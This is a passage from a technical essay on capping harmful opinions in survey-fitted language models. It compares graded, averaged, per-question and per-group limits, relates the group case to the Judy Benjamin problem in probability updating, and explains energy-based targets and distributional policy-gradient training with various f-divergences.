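|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| 1% cap on H | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Average score at most 0.081, reverse KL | 59.4% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Average score at most 0.081, forward KL | 65.3% | 22.0% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| 1% cap on D and H together | 49.5% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1% cap on every answer scored above 0 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.2% |

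With the graded limit and reverse KL, A becomes 21 times as common as D, instead of five times. The developer wanted less of H, but the limit counts D as half a violation and C as almost a third of one, so it reduces them too. Ten people choosing B count as much toward the limit as one choosing H, and the exact scores seem hard to defend. Squaring every score keeps the answers in the same order of harm, but D is then at 5.0% instead of 2.8% when H reaches 1%.

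Limiting the average score also doesn't directly limit H. Forward KL meets the same limit of 0.081 with H at 2.2%. To reduce H to 1% under forward KL, the developer would have to lower the average to 0.043, which would raise A to 79% and lower D to 1.3%.

Grading the answers still has some merit, because a plain cap on H lets D rise from 8% to 9%, and a developer who regards D as a mild form of the same prejudice may not want it to grow at all. A second maximum, on D, solves this more cleanly than an average score does. With D held at 8% and H at 1%, the other answers keep their relative proportions, at 45.5% for A, 27.3% for B and 18.2% for C. Every strictly convex f-divergence gives this result.

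Converting grades into a yes-or-no set requires a threshold. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) starts from Microsoft's severity scale of 0 to 7, merges it into four levels, and counts anything above zero as harmful for its yes-or-no measure. That threshold may suit a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous help. On the survey question, it would place B, C, D and H in the harmful set, and a 1% cap on that set would leave a public that chooses A 99% of the time.

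Developers can train the harm detector on grades and still apply the limit equally to everything above a threshold. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which concerns models that check images and text, found that training on five grades instead of two produced the largest improvement of any single change it compared.

### Every question or an average over questions

If 2% of people gave a harmful answer to one question and 40% did to another, a model with a 5% cap on each question leaves the first at 2% and lowers the second to 5%. With a 5% cap on their average instead, the closest model under reverse KL puts them at 0.3% and 9.7% (0.4% and 9.6% under forward KL). The second question is then at nearly twice the nominal limit, while the first, where harmful answers were already rare, loses most of them.

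An average cap works like a fixed penalty, with one weight (here 1.83) for the whole questionnaire. It scales every acceptable opinion by a factor of 1.02 on the first question and 1.51 on the second, compared with 1 and 1.58 under separate caps.

The average cap keeps the model closer to the surveys overall. Reverse KL summed over both questions is 0.243 with the average cap and 0.333 with separate caps. Part of the difference arises because the average cap allows more harm, since separate caps leave an average harmful share of only 3.5%. But an average cap of 3.5% would still give a lower reverse KL, 0.304. A developer who cares only about total fit and total harm should therefore prefer the average cap.

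Most products have users who read individual answers, though, and a user who asks the second question gets no benefit from a low rate of harmful answers to the first. The average also depends on which questions go into it. If the developer adds eight questions to which nobody gives a harmful answer, the survey average falls to 4.2%. The cap then has no effect, and the model can give harmful answers to the second question 40% of the time. The share of harmful answers users see also depends on how often they ask each question. If the model has been fitted to an equal mix but users ask the second question nine times out of ten, 8.7% of all answers are harmful, not 5%.

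Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the general problem "safety compensation". In the training they studied, a cost model gives each response a number, which is positive if the response is unsafe and negative or zero if it is safe. The limit applies to the average cost. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

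Their experiments show the same thing at a larger scale. A standard method with an average limit brought the mean cost for Alpaca-7B down to −12.5, far below the limit of zero, but 9.4% of its responses were still unsafe. For the smaller Llama3.2-3B, the mean cost was −6.9 and 23% of responses were unsafe. Negative costs make the problem worse because the negative cost of a very safe response can offset the positive cost of an unsafe one. A yes-or-no score never falls below zero, so it avoids this effect, but as the two survey questions show, a low score on one question can still make up for a high score on another.

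Peng and colleagues changed the method so that only positive costs count. The share of unsafe responses fell to 3.9% for Alpaca-7B and 8.5% for Llama3.2-3B. These figures are probably too low, because they come from the same cost model used in training. On a partly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 49% of Alpaca-7B's responses unsafe under the standard method and 28% under the new one. Both evaluations show an improvement, but the absolute level depends heavily on the judge.

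Peng and colleagues aim for a pointwise limit, which every possible response must meet. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers usually limit the average instead because a condition on every response is hard to solve with neural networks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions intermediate methods, some of which require the limit to hold with high confidence, while others constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean. A 1% cap on each survey question is also intermediate, since it allows a few harmful answers but a low rate on one question can't offset a high rate on another.

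### The whole population or each group

Opinions differ between groups, so a limit on H mostly affects the groups that choose it most often. Suppose the model simulates a public by generating both people and their answers. One group makes up 30% of the population, and 30% of its members choose H, compared with 4.3% of everyone else. Out of every 100 people, the 30 in the group give 3 answers of A, 4 of B, 8 of C, 6 of D and 9 of H. The other 70 give 37, 20, 8, 2 and 3, in the same order. The totals are 40, 24, 16, 8 and 12, as before.

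| Rule | Group's share of the simulated public | H within the group | H among everyone else | A, B, C, D overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 30% | 4.3% | 40, 24, 16, 8 |
| 1% cap on the total | 24.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 45, 27, 18, 9 |
| 1% cap within the group only, reverse KL | 23.9% | 1% | 4.3% | 43.6, 26.2, 17.7, 8.9 |
| 1% cap within the group only, forward KL | 30% | 1% | 4.3% | 41.2, 25.7, 19.3, 10.5 |
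| 1% cap on the total, group sizes fixed, reverse KL | 30% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 42.7, 26.4, 19.5, 10.4 |
| 1% cap within each part, group sizes fixed | 30% | 1% | 1% | 42.5, 26.3, 19.6, 10.6 |

A 1% cap on the total keeps the four acceptable opinions in their survey proportions, but it shrinks the group from 30% of the public to 24.4%. Three quarters of the people who chose H belong to the group, so most of the probability removed comes from the group, while the replacement is spread over acceptable answers from the whole public. A simulated town meeting of 100 people would include 24 members of the group instead of 30, so the group would be underrepresented on every topic, including those unrelated to the prejudice.

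This problem arises when the model itself selects whom to simulate, but not when the prompt names the group, as in the models of Suh and colleagues, because the prompt writer then decides how many people of each group to simulate.

A developer might respond by capping H within the group. Under reverse KL, this shrinks the group even further, to 23.9%. Bringing H from 30% to 1% among the group's members adds a penalty of 0.01 ln(0.01/0.30) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.70) = 0.309, which reverse KL multiplies by the group's share of the *model's* output. Shrinking the group therefore reduces the penalty. The best compromise between reducing it and matching the group's survey share multiplies the group's survey weight by *e*^(−0.309) = 0.734, which turns 30 to 70 into 22 to 70, or 23.9%. Forward KL multiplies its corresponding penalty by the group's share in the *survey*. That share is fixed, so shrinking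 the group doesn't reduce the penalty, and the group stays at 30%.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

Philosophers have argued about this effect for more than forty years. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) takes its example from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during war games in an area divided between her own Blue Army and the Red Army. Each army's territory contains a headquarters area and a second-company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her side then radios that, if she is in Red territory, there is a 3/4 chance that she is in its headquarters area.

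Minimizing reverse KL subject to this message raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 50% to 53%. A message giving a chance of 7/8 would have raised it to 58%. Yet the message seems to contain no information about which territory she is in. Van Fraassen remarks that the shift looks like wishful thinking that grows stronger as the danger increases. In the survey, the group corresponds to Red territory, and limiting H among its members makes a simulated person less likely to belong to the group.

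In a footnote to the same article, van Fraassen gives a defence that he credits to a colleague named Williams. As the chance in the message approaches 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. At exactly 1, Judy has learned that she is not in the Red second-company area. Ordinary conditioning then leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is also 2/3. A rule that always kept Blue at 1/2 would have to jump to 2/3 when the chance reached 1. The same pattern appears in the survey. As the cap within the group approaches zero, the group's share under reverse KL approaches 21/91 = 23.1%, which is the share that remains if the developer deletes the group's H answers and renormalizes. Forward KL keeps the group at 30% for every cap above zero.

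Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), reject the argument from the limiting case. In their example, Sarah plans to have drinks with Marian at a hotel and thinks they can sit inside if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that they cannot have their drinks in that case. Sarah should stop expecting drinks in the rain, but she has no reason to think rain less likely. By the same reasoning, Judy should not change her probability of being in Red territory. Douven and Romeijn show that Jeffrey's rule gives this answer once the unchanged probability is part of the input, and that minimizing forward KL gives it automatically.

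They do not think this works in every case. In another example, Kate hears that if Henry robbed a jeweller, he also shot the jeweller. She doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, so she becomes more confident that he is not the robber. For such cases, they propose a Hellinger distance that weights each possibility according to how reluctant the person is to change its probability, and they concede that choosing the weights may be a matter of judgement.

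Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, which first appeared in 1997, also get 1/2, but by a different method. They treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, spread Judy's uncertainty evenly over all the beliefs headquarters might have, and apply ordinary conditioning. The answer depends on assumptions about what else headquarters might have said. They doubt that any mechanical rule can replace thinking about where information comes from.

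Supporters of the reverse KL answer defend it with a counting argument. They divide the map into many small plots of equal size and consider every set of plots in which the Red ones split three to one, as the message requires. If all such sets are equally likely, about 55% of the plots in a typical set are Blue, so treating the possibilities evenly also favours Blue.

McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, criticizes both reverse KL and the rule of always answering 1/2. Under reverse KL, Judy's probability of Blue never falls and almost always rises, whatever ratio the officer reports. She could therefore predict the rise and should have raised her probability before hearing the report. Always answering 1/2 is inconsistent too, he argues, because the officer could convey the same information by describing a different pair of areas, and the rule would then give a different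 result. In the limiting case, he places the right answer between 1/2 and 2/3.

Eva and colleagues favour forward KL, but they add that the person receiving a message must first decide whether it is evidence about the condition in its "if" clause. In their example, a scientist learns that one of her hypotheses makes a certain experimental result likely. She should trust the hypothesis more if she already expected that result, and less if she expected the opposite. When a message is not evidence about its condition, the recipient can explicitly require that the condition's probability stay the same. Eva and colleagues prove that all f-divergences then give the answer that forward KL gives without this requirement.

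That result mostly settles the question for a developer, whose position is easier than Judy's. A cap is a decision about what the model may say, so it carries no information about how many people belong to the group. If the caps apply within groups, the developer can take the group sizes from a census or the survey itself and fix them as a second requirement, and the direction of KL then no longer affects the result. If the developer fixes the group sizes but caps only the total, the requirements overlap and different divergences can again give different results. *Updating Probabilities* gives the form of the solution for reverse KL, in which each combination of group and answer receives one factor for every limited set it belongs to.

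Fixing the group sizes changes the overall mix of acceptable opinions. When the group loses its H answers but keeps its 30% share, its acceptable opinions fill the gap, and these lean towards C and D. With a 1% cap in each part of the population, the overall shares become A 42.5%, B 26.3%, C 19.6% and D 10.6%, so A is only four times as common as D. The proportions among acceptable opinions stay the same within the group and among everyone else, but not in the total. Keeping the group sizes and all three sets of proportions is possible only in special cases, for example if both parts of the population chose H equally often or divided their acceptable answers in the same way.

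Which proportions to protect depends on what users see. If they see simulated people with identities, as in the town meeting, the developer should fix the group sizes and accept the shift in the total. If they see one unattributed opinion at a time, they can't notice that the group has shrunk, and a cap on the total preserves the mix of opinions they see.

Equal caps also hide a real difference. Members of the group choose H seven times as often as other people in the survey, but a 1% cap in each part makes the two rates equal. A cap on the total leaves H at 3.1% in the group and 0.3% elsewhere. This keeps the difference visible but attributes most of the remaining prejudice to one group, so a developer worried about stereotypes will probably prefer equal caps.

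### Who draws the boundary

The classification of D affects the acceptable opinions more abruptly than any other choice. A 1% cap raises D from 8% to 9% if D counts as acceptable, but cuts it to 0.4% if D counts as harmful. When annotators, the people who label examples for a developer, decide by majority vote, a few of them can determine the classification. D is kept if 45 out of 100 call it harmful and almost eliminated if 55 do.

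Annotators also tend to disagree about answers like D. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, and finds that the disagreement lies at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive language. Some researchers try to avoid majority voting by modelling each annotator separately, but this approach widened the gap in agreement on the boundary cases.

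What counts as harmful depends on who the annotators are. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), members of a targeted group and outsiders rated the same content for toxicity. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asian people. Using members' ratings instead of outsiders' would therefore shrink the set of content counted as harmful for some groups and enlarge it for others. Members of a group also disagree with each other, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that a simple division into insiders and outsiders misses this variety.

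The wording of the labelling instructions can also change harm ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), annotators rated generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). Average ratings ranged from 0.77 to 1.20 across demographic groups when annotators were asked how harmful the image was to themselves, and from 1.15 to 1.36 when they were asked how harmful it would be to others. People seem to assume that others are more easily hurt than they are, and they agree more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also found more agreement on harm to others, and women gave higher ratings than men on both questions. These numbers are for images and don't carry over to survey answers, but a developer writing labelling instructions also has to choose which kind of harm to ask about.

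*PluriHarms* (2026) criticizes the habit of averaging disagreement away as noise. To reflect disagreement, one could score each answer by the share of annotators who call it harmful, but a limit on the average of that score is still a graded limit and has the same effect on mild views. Suppose nobody objects to A, 10% object to B, 30% to C, half to D and everyone to H. The scores are then the same as in the earlier example, and D falls to 2.8%, losing about two thirds of its original share.

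Dividing the answers into tiers makes better use of the disagreement. The strict cap can apply to answers that a large majority of every annotator group considers harmful, and disputed answers can have a higher maximum, such as their share in the survey. D then stays at 8% however the last few annotators vote.

Having a language model decide which views count as harmful takes less work but doesn't make the decision more neutral. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) put different target groups into otherwise identical hateful sentences, and two of the models failed to detect hate against women more often than hate against the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A cap that relied on such a model would allow more prejudice against women than its stated level.

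### How low to set the cap

Papers on constrained training offer little guidance on how to choose the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it as "a predefined safety threshold", and Peng and colleagues set it to zero for convenience, which works because their cost scores have no natural unit. A 1% share of harmful answers has a concrete meaning, so a developer can decide how much exposure is tolerable and set the limit accordingly.

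Suppose a typical user reads 50 sampled answers, all to questions on which the harmful share sits at the cap. With a 1% cap, the chance that at least one answer is harmful is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a cap of about 0.1%. At a million answers a day, a 0.1% cap still allows 1,000 harmful ones, so a developer who thinks about total output instead of individual users may want a lower figure. What chance or total is acceptable remains a judgment, but these calculations give people outside the company something more concrete to dispute than an arbitrary percentage.

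A stricter level barely changes the shares of the acceptable opinions. Tightening the cap on H from 1% to 0.1% moves A from 45.0% to 45.4% and D from 9.0% to 9.1%, because it frees only 0.9 points to redistribute. If people disagree about the level, the developer can choose the lower figure without much distortion. But if the developer is equally cautious about which opinions are harmful and counts D among them, the limit cuts D, which 8% of the public holds, by 95%.

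## Training a model to a capped target with an energy-based model

For a question with lettered answers, the capped target is five numbers (45%, 27%, 18%, 9% and 1%), and a developer can train on them with forward KL, as Suh and colleagues do with survey shares. Free text is harder because people can state opinion A in countless ways, and the survey gives the share who hold A but no probability for any particular sentence. The developer needs a target distribution over whole texts and a way to train a network towards it without samples from it.

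In generation with distributional control, Khalifa and colleagues first work out the ideal distribution as an energy-based model, which gives every text an unnormalized score, and then train an ordinary language model to imitate it. They designed the method to reach exact averages over a single distribution of texts, so a developer who wants a maximum on each of many questions has to adapt it.

### A target for whole texts

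The method starts from a language model *a* that already writes fluently. The developer chooses features, which are functions that give each text a number, and sets a target average for each. For the survey question, the natural choice is five yes-or-no features, one for each opinion. The feature for A is 1 if a text states opinion A and 0 otherwise. A classifier has to compute these values. Khalifa and colleagues used simple rules, identifying biographies of women by their proportion of female pronouns and identifying professions by lists of words.

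The required averages are the capped shares of 0.45, 0.27, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.01. They add up to one, so every text must also state one of the five opinions, which is a pointwise constraint.

Requiring 0.01 for H alone would not be enough to match public opinion. The method stays as close as it can to *a*, which isn't based on the survey, so the other views would keep their relative proportions from *a*. For example, if *a* states A 70% of the time, B and C 10% each, and D and H 5% each, limiting only H gives 72.9% for A, 10.4% each for B and C, 5.2% for D and 1% for H.

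Exact averages can also make harmful answers more common. If only 0.5% of people choose the harmful answer to a question, requiring an average of 1% would make the model choose it twice as often as the public does. The developer should therefore check each question before setting its averages, and require the survey's own shares where they already meet the cap.

Many distributions over texts have the required averages. Khalifa and colleagues take the one with the smallest KL divergence from *a*, and use a theorem of Csiszár and Shields to find its form. If at least one distribution meets the requirements, the closest one is unique, and for every text *x* that the requirements permit at all, its probability is

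$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,e^{\sum_i \lambda_i\phi_i(x)}$$

Here φᵢ is a feature and λᵢ is its multiplier. Dividing by *Z*, the sum of all the scores, makes the probabilities add up to one. This is exponential tilting with one multiplier per feature. Every text that states a given opinion gets the same factor, so the different ways of stating it keep their relative frequencies.

In the simplest case, the model *a* already copies the survey, and only H needs a multiplier, −ln 13.5 = −2.60. The total scores of the five opinions are then 0.40, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.12/13.5 = 0.0089. Dividing them by their sum, *Z* = 0.889, gives 45%, 27%, 18%, 9% and 1%. For the model that states A 70% of the time, the factors are 0.64 for A, 2.7 for B, 1.8 for C and D, and 0.2 for H.

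No finite multiplier can enforce a cap of zero, so the target in the theorem gives zero probability to every text that the requirements rule out. If all the requirements are pointwise, the exponential part disappears, and the target is *a* restricted to the permitted texts and renormalized.

Khalifa and colleagues measure closeness with the KL divergence from the new distribution to *a*. Because the requirements fix the total for every opinion, any other strictly convex f-divergence would give the same target.

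The theorem also includes an identity for any other distribution *c* that meets the requirements:

$$\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,a)=\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a)$$

The divergence from *a* penalizes a model for repeating the same wording. Suppose *a* has 1,000 equally likely ways of stating each opinion, and a trained model gives the five opinions in exactly the right shares but always uses the same sentence for each. Counting the opinions would not reveal this repetition, but the model's divergence from *a* is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, larger than it would be if the model used all the wordings equally often.

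### Fitting the multipliers

Nobody can add up the scores of all possible texts, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate the averages from a sample. They draw *N* texts from *a* (20,000 in the experiments with distributional constraints), weight each text by the exponential factor it would receive, and compute the weighted average of every feature:

$$\hat\mu(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x_j)}\,\phi(x_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x_j)}}$$

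This is importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another that is harder to sample from. The same samples work for every value of the multipliers, so a standard gradient method can adjust the multipliers until the estimated averages approach the required ones.

The gradient method needs a stopping point, and the published one is far too loose for a cap. Khalifa and colleagues stopped when the squared errors, summed over the features, fell below 0.01. With a single feature, that permits an error of 0.1, ten times a 1% cap. In the survey question, an exact copy of the survey has a summed squared error of only 0.016. If H falls while the acceptable opinions keep their proportions, the sum drops below 0.01 when H reaches 9.7%. The fit could stop there, and the developer would then train a network on a target with almost 10% H instead of 1%.

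Because the five opinions don't overlap, the developer can calculate the multipliers directly instead of using the gradient method. Each opinion's factor is its required share divided by its share in the sample, and its multiplier is the logarithm of that factor. The only remaining error comes from sampling. With 2,000 texts and a true harmful share of 12%, the standard error of H in the resulting target is about 0.07 percentage points, which is tolerable for a 1% cap.

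There is no such formula when features overlap. If the developer also wants to keep a group at 30% of the simulated public, a text can count towards both the group and an opinion, so the developer needs the gradient method again. A stopping point of 0.000001 would keep every average within 0.1 percentage points of its requirement, provided the sample is large enough for that precision.

Each question in a capped questionnaire also needs its own multipliers and its own value of *Z*. A single multiplier for H across the whole questionnaire would act as a fixed penalty. Go and colleagues describe a version of the method for many prompts that gives each prompt its own target and minimizes the average divergence over prompts. They tested it on news summaries, which had to contain at least four names of people, places or other entities, all present in the original article, and on Python functions,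 which had to run without an error. Both conditions are pointwise, so neither task needed multipliers.

Drawing 2,000 texts for each of the 3,229 training questions in SubPOP would take about 6.5 million texts, which is a lot but not prohibitive. Khalifa and colleagues needed roughly 48 hours to draw a million texts from the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. At that speed, the job would take about 13 days. Fitting each population group separately would multiply that time.

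Changing the cap afterwards takes little computation at this stage. Moving it from 1% to 0.1% lowers the multiplier for H by a further 2.31 and needs no new sample. Khalifa and colleagues also prove that adding a requirement to the existing solution, while keeping the old ones, leads to the same target as starting from scratch. The network itself still needs more training in either case.

### Training a network to write from the target

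The energy-based model's scores can be used to calculate that one text should be twice as likely as another, without knowing *Z*. But the model can't write text, because it scores only finished texts, and a language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a second network, π, which starts as a copy of *a*, to minimize the forward KL divergence from the target *p* to π.

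With a supply of texts from *p*, this would be ordinary supervised training. Khalifa and colleagues have no such supply, so they draw texts from a proposal *q* and correct for the difference with a weight. Writing *P*(*x*) for the unnormalized score, each text *x* changes the network's parameters θ by

$$\alpha\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes *x* more likely, and α sets the size of the step. If *q* matches the survey and the target is the capped distribution, the weight (after division by *Z*) is 1.125 for a text that states an acceptable opinion and 0.083 for a text that states H. Each sampled text is therefore pushed up in probability, even a harmful one, but the push is 13.5 times as large for an acceptable text. Since the probabilities have to add up to one, the overall probability of H falls.

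The proposal *q* begins as *a* and changes during training. At intervals, the algorithm estimates how far π and *q* are from the target, and replaces *q* with π if π is closer. Khalifa and colleagues call this KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient. To test the replacement step, they trained GPT-2 to include a given word, using words that originally appeared in about one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Training with a fixed proposal was slower each time, and the gap widened as the word became rarer, because a fixed proposal almost never produces the texts the network should learn from.

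Capping a model that already matches the survey is easier, because 88% of the texts sampled from it are acceptable from the start. Adapting the proposal matters more if the original model rarely states an acceptable opinion that many people hold.

The weights also make training noisy. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), point out that the update has the same form as one in reinforcement learning, where researchers reduce noise by subtracting the average reward. The average weight here is always *Z*, or 1 after normalization. Subtracting 1 from the normalized weights in the survey example gives +0.125 for acceptable texts and −0.917 for H, so an update on a harmful text now lowers its probability. The average update stays the same, but individual updates vary less.

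In one test, the required word was "amazing" and each update used 256 texts. With the subtraction, half of the network's texts contained the word after a million samples, but without it the share never reached half. Larger batches also reduce noise but use more samples. With 2,048 texts per update, the method with the subtraction needed four million samples to reach half.

### How close the trained networks came

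Khalifa and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which they had trained further on 700,000 biographies from Wikipedia. The runs with required averages gave these results:

| Run | Requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average | Women 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four averages at once | Science 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
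| | Business 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Sports only | Sports 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| Art only | Art 100% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| | Women 50% | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| Business only | Business 100% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| | Women 50% | 7.4% | 37.7% |
| Science only | Science 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

In the run with four averages, the sports target is the closest example here to a cap, because the aim was to make sports biographies rarer. Business started less than a percentage point from its target, so it shows little. The share of sports biographies fell four fifths of the way from 19.5% to the 10% target. If training on the survey question got equally far, H would fall from 12% to 3.2%, more than three times the 1% cap.

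Some of the shortfall may have arisen before the network was trained. When the requirement was 50% women, the loose stopping point allowed a target with only 40%, so a network that reached 36.7% may have matched its target fairly closely. This cannot explain the result for science, which fell about 20 points short, far more than the stopping point allows.

In the last four runs, which Khalifa and colleagues call hybrid, every biography had to be about one profession, but 7% to 25% of the texts broke this rule. A capped question in free text has the same structure, since every text must state one of the five opinions and each opinion must make up a set share of the texts. Before training, most survey prompts would produce relevant answers much more often than the 1% to 18% in these runs, so a smaller error seems likely, but the method doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

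The energy-based model meets the cap exactly, but the network only approximates it. Forward KL has no extra penalty for exceeding the cap on H, and a small excess adds fairly little to the loss. A network that gives H 3.2% of the time, with the acceptable opinions in the right proportions, has a forward KL of 0.011 from the capped target. A network that respects the cap but gives D 5% of the time instead of 9%, with the difference going to A, has a forward KL of 0.015. Minimizing forward KL would therefore favor the first network, even though it exceeds the cap.

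Khalifa and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to test whether a network of this size could meet a strict requirement at all. From a million texts by GPT-2, they kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", set aside 500 to check progress, and trained on the rest. These texts are samples from the ideal target, so the test avoids the noise of weighting. When the network performed best on the 500 texts, only 56% of its output contained the word. Further training raised that percentage, but by then the network was memorizing its examples. Because there were only about 4,100 training texts, the result may reflect a shortage of data as much as a shortage of capacity.

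### What a penalty did instead

Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with the then-standard penalized approach on 17 pointwise requirements: nine single words, four word lists, and four classifiers for qualities such as positive sentiment. The penalized approach rewards a text for meeting the requirement and subtracts a penalty as the trained model moves away from the original. It met the requirements slightly more often on average, but its training was less stable and its texts were less varied.

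In one of the worst cases, where the requirement was a "very positive" text, 4,418 of 10,000 samples from the penalized model were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. Another 3,560 were a single slogan about being the first to know the news. Khalifa and colleagues found this kind of repetition in 5 of the 17 tests.

In principle, a penalty needn't cause this repetition. Korbak and colleagues prove that maximizing a reward *r* minus a KL penalty of weight β is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence from the network to the target *a*(*x*)*e*^(*r*(*x*)/β), renormalized. In that target, texts with the same reward keep their original proportions. If the reward is −1 for H and 0 for everything else, the target is the same as the one given by the fixed penalty in the earlier calculations, with λ = 1/β, and β = 0.384 lowers H from 12% to 1%. The repetition therefore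 came from the training, during which the network settled on a few rewarded sentences and did not spread its probability out again.

Using the energy-based model as a reward causes a different problem. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a network to maximize the average of *P*(*x*), and all 10,000 of its samples were the sentence about journalism. The objective itself causes this, because a network gets the highest average by producing the single best-scoring text every time. On the survey question, this approach would give one phrasing of one opinion, which would probably pass any cap on H.

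### Other divergences

Forward KL is a choice, and Go and colleagues generalize the training method so that it can minimize any f-divergence. They call the result f-DPG. They prove that one training rule covers the whole family. The network writes a text *x*, and the trainer divides the network's current probability for that text by the target probability. If *t* is this ratio, the text changes the network's parameters by

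$$-\alpha\,f'(t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$$

Here *f*′ is the slope of the divergence's function, and it determines the size and direction of the push. Go and colleagues call the negative of this slope a pseudo-reward because it takes the place of the reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary reward, it changes as the network changes, and it raises an opinion's probability only while the network gives that opinion too rarely.

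The next table gives the pseudo-rewards for a network that still copies the survey, using the formulas that Go and colleagues list. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the KL divergence of the target from the average of the target and network distributions, plus the KL divergence of the network from that same average.

| Divergence | Acceptable text, 1% cap | H, 1% cap | H, cap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
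| Forward KL | 1.125 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.061 | −0.613 | −0.693 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reverse KL | −0.882 | −3.485 | −∞ |

Adding the same number to every pseudo-reward in a row leaves the average update unchanged, so only the differences within the row matter. This is why reverse KL works even though all its entries are negative.

The last column covers forbidden texts, whose target probability is zero. Forward KL gives a forbidden text no direct signal, and its probability falls only because permitted texts gain. With the subtraction that Korbak and colleagues recommend, the text gets a signal of −1. Jensen–Shannon and total variation give it a bounded push downwards. Under reverse KL the push is infinite, so Go and colleagues could not use reverse KL when the target banned every text that lacked a given word.

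A small positive cap avoids this difficulty. Even at a cap of 0.01%, the pseudo-reward for H under reverse KL is −8.1, which is large in magnitude but usable. A developer who wants something close to a ban while training with reverse KL can therefore set a tiny cap instead of zero.

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on tasks involving sentiment, required words, social bias, summaries and code, mostly with the smallest GPT-2. Training with a given divergence usually didn't give the best result as measured by that same divergence. On the tasks with required words, forward KL did worse than every alternative they could use, even when they measured the result in forward KL. They suspect that noise is the cause, because forward KL gives a very large weight to a text that the network rarely generates but that is much more probable under the target, and a few such texts can dominate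 an update. Averaged over four words, 45% of the texts contained the required word after training with forward KL, 60% with total variation or reverse KL, and 66% with Jensen–Shannon.

One of the bias tasks measured something close to prejudice. A classifier scored how respectfully GPT-2's texts described religious groups, averaging 0.385 for Muslims and 0.568 for Christians. Go and colleagues required an average of 0.568 for Muslims too. Training raised the ratio of the two scores from 0.68 to 0.80 on average, which closed a little over a third of the gap.

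Total variation did poorly on this task. Its pseudo-reward is +0.5 or −0.5 however small the misfit, so a network that starts close to its target keeps receiving full-sized updates in both directions. A model that copies the survey and only has to move 11 points would probably have the same trouble, because the acceptable opinions start at 0.889 times their target shares and a slight overshoot would reverse the sign of the pseudo-reward.

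### When the network cannot match the target

The four divergences have the same best solution only if the network can reproduce the capped target exactly. Real networks use the same parameters for thousands of questions, so they can usually only approximate the target.

An artificial example shows how the compromise depends on the divergence. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two questions, so it gives the same shares for both. The target shares for the first question are the usual 45%, 27%, 18%, 9% and 1%. The second question has the same 1% cap, but the target shares for its acceptable opinions are 20%, 30%, 48.9% and 0.1%.

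| | A | B | C | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, first question | 45% | 27% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Target, second question | 20% | 30% | 48.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Best compromise, forward KL | 32.5% | 28.5% | 33.5% | 4.6% | 1% |
| Best compromise, reverse KL | 33.3% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Minimizing the sum of the two forward KL divergences gives the ordinary average of the targets, while reverse KL gives their geometric mean (the square root of their product), renormalized. Because D is rare on one question, reverse KL nearly removes it from both. On the first question, where D is an acceptable view that 9% should express, its share drops to 1.1%.

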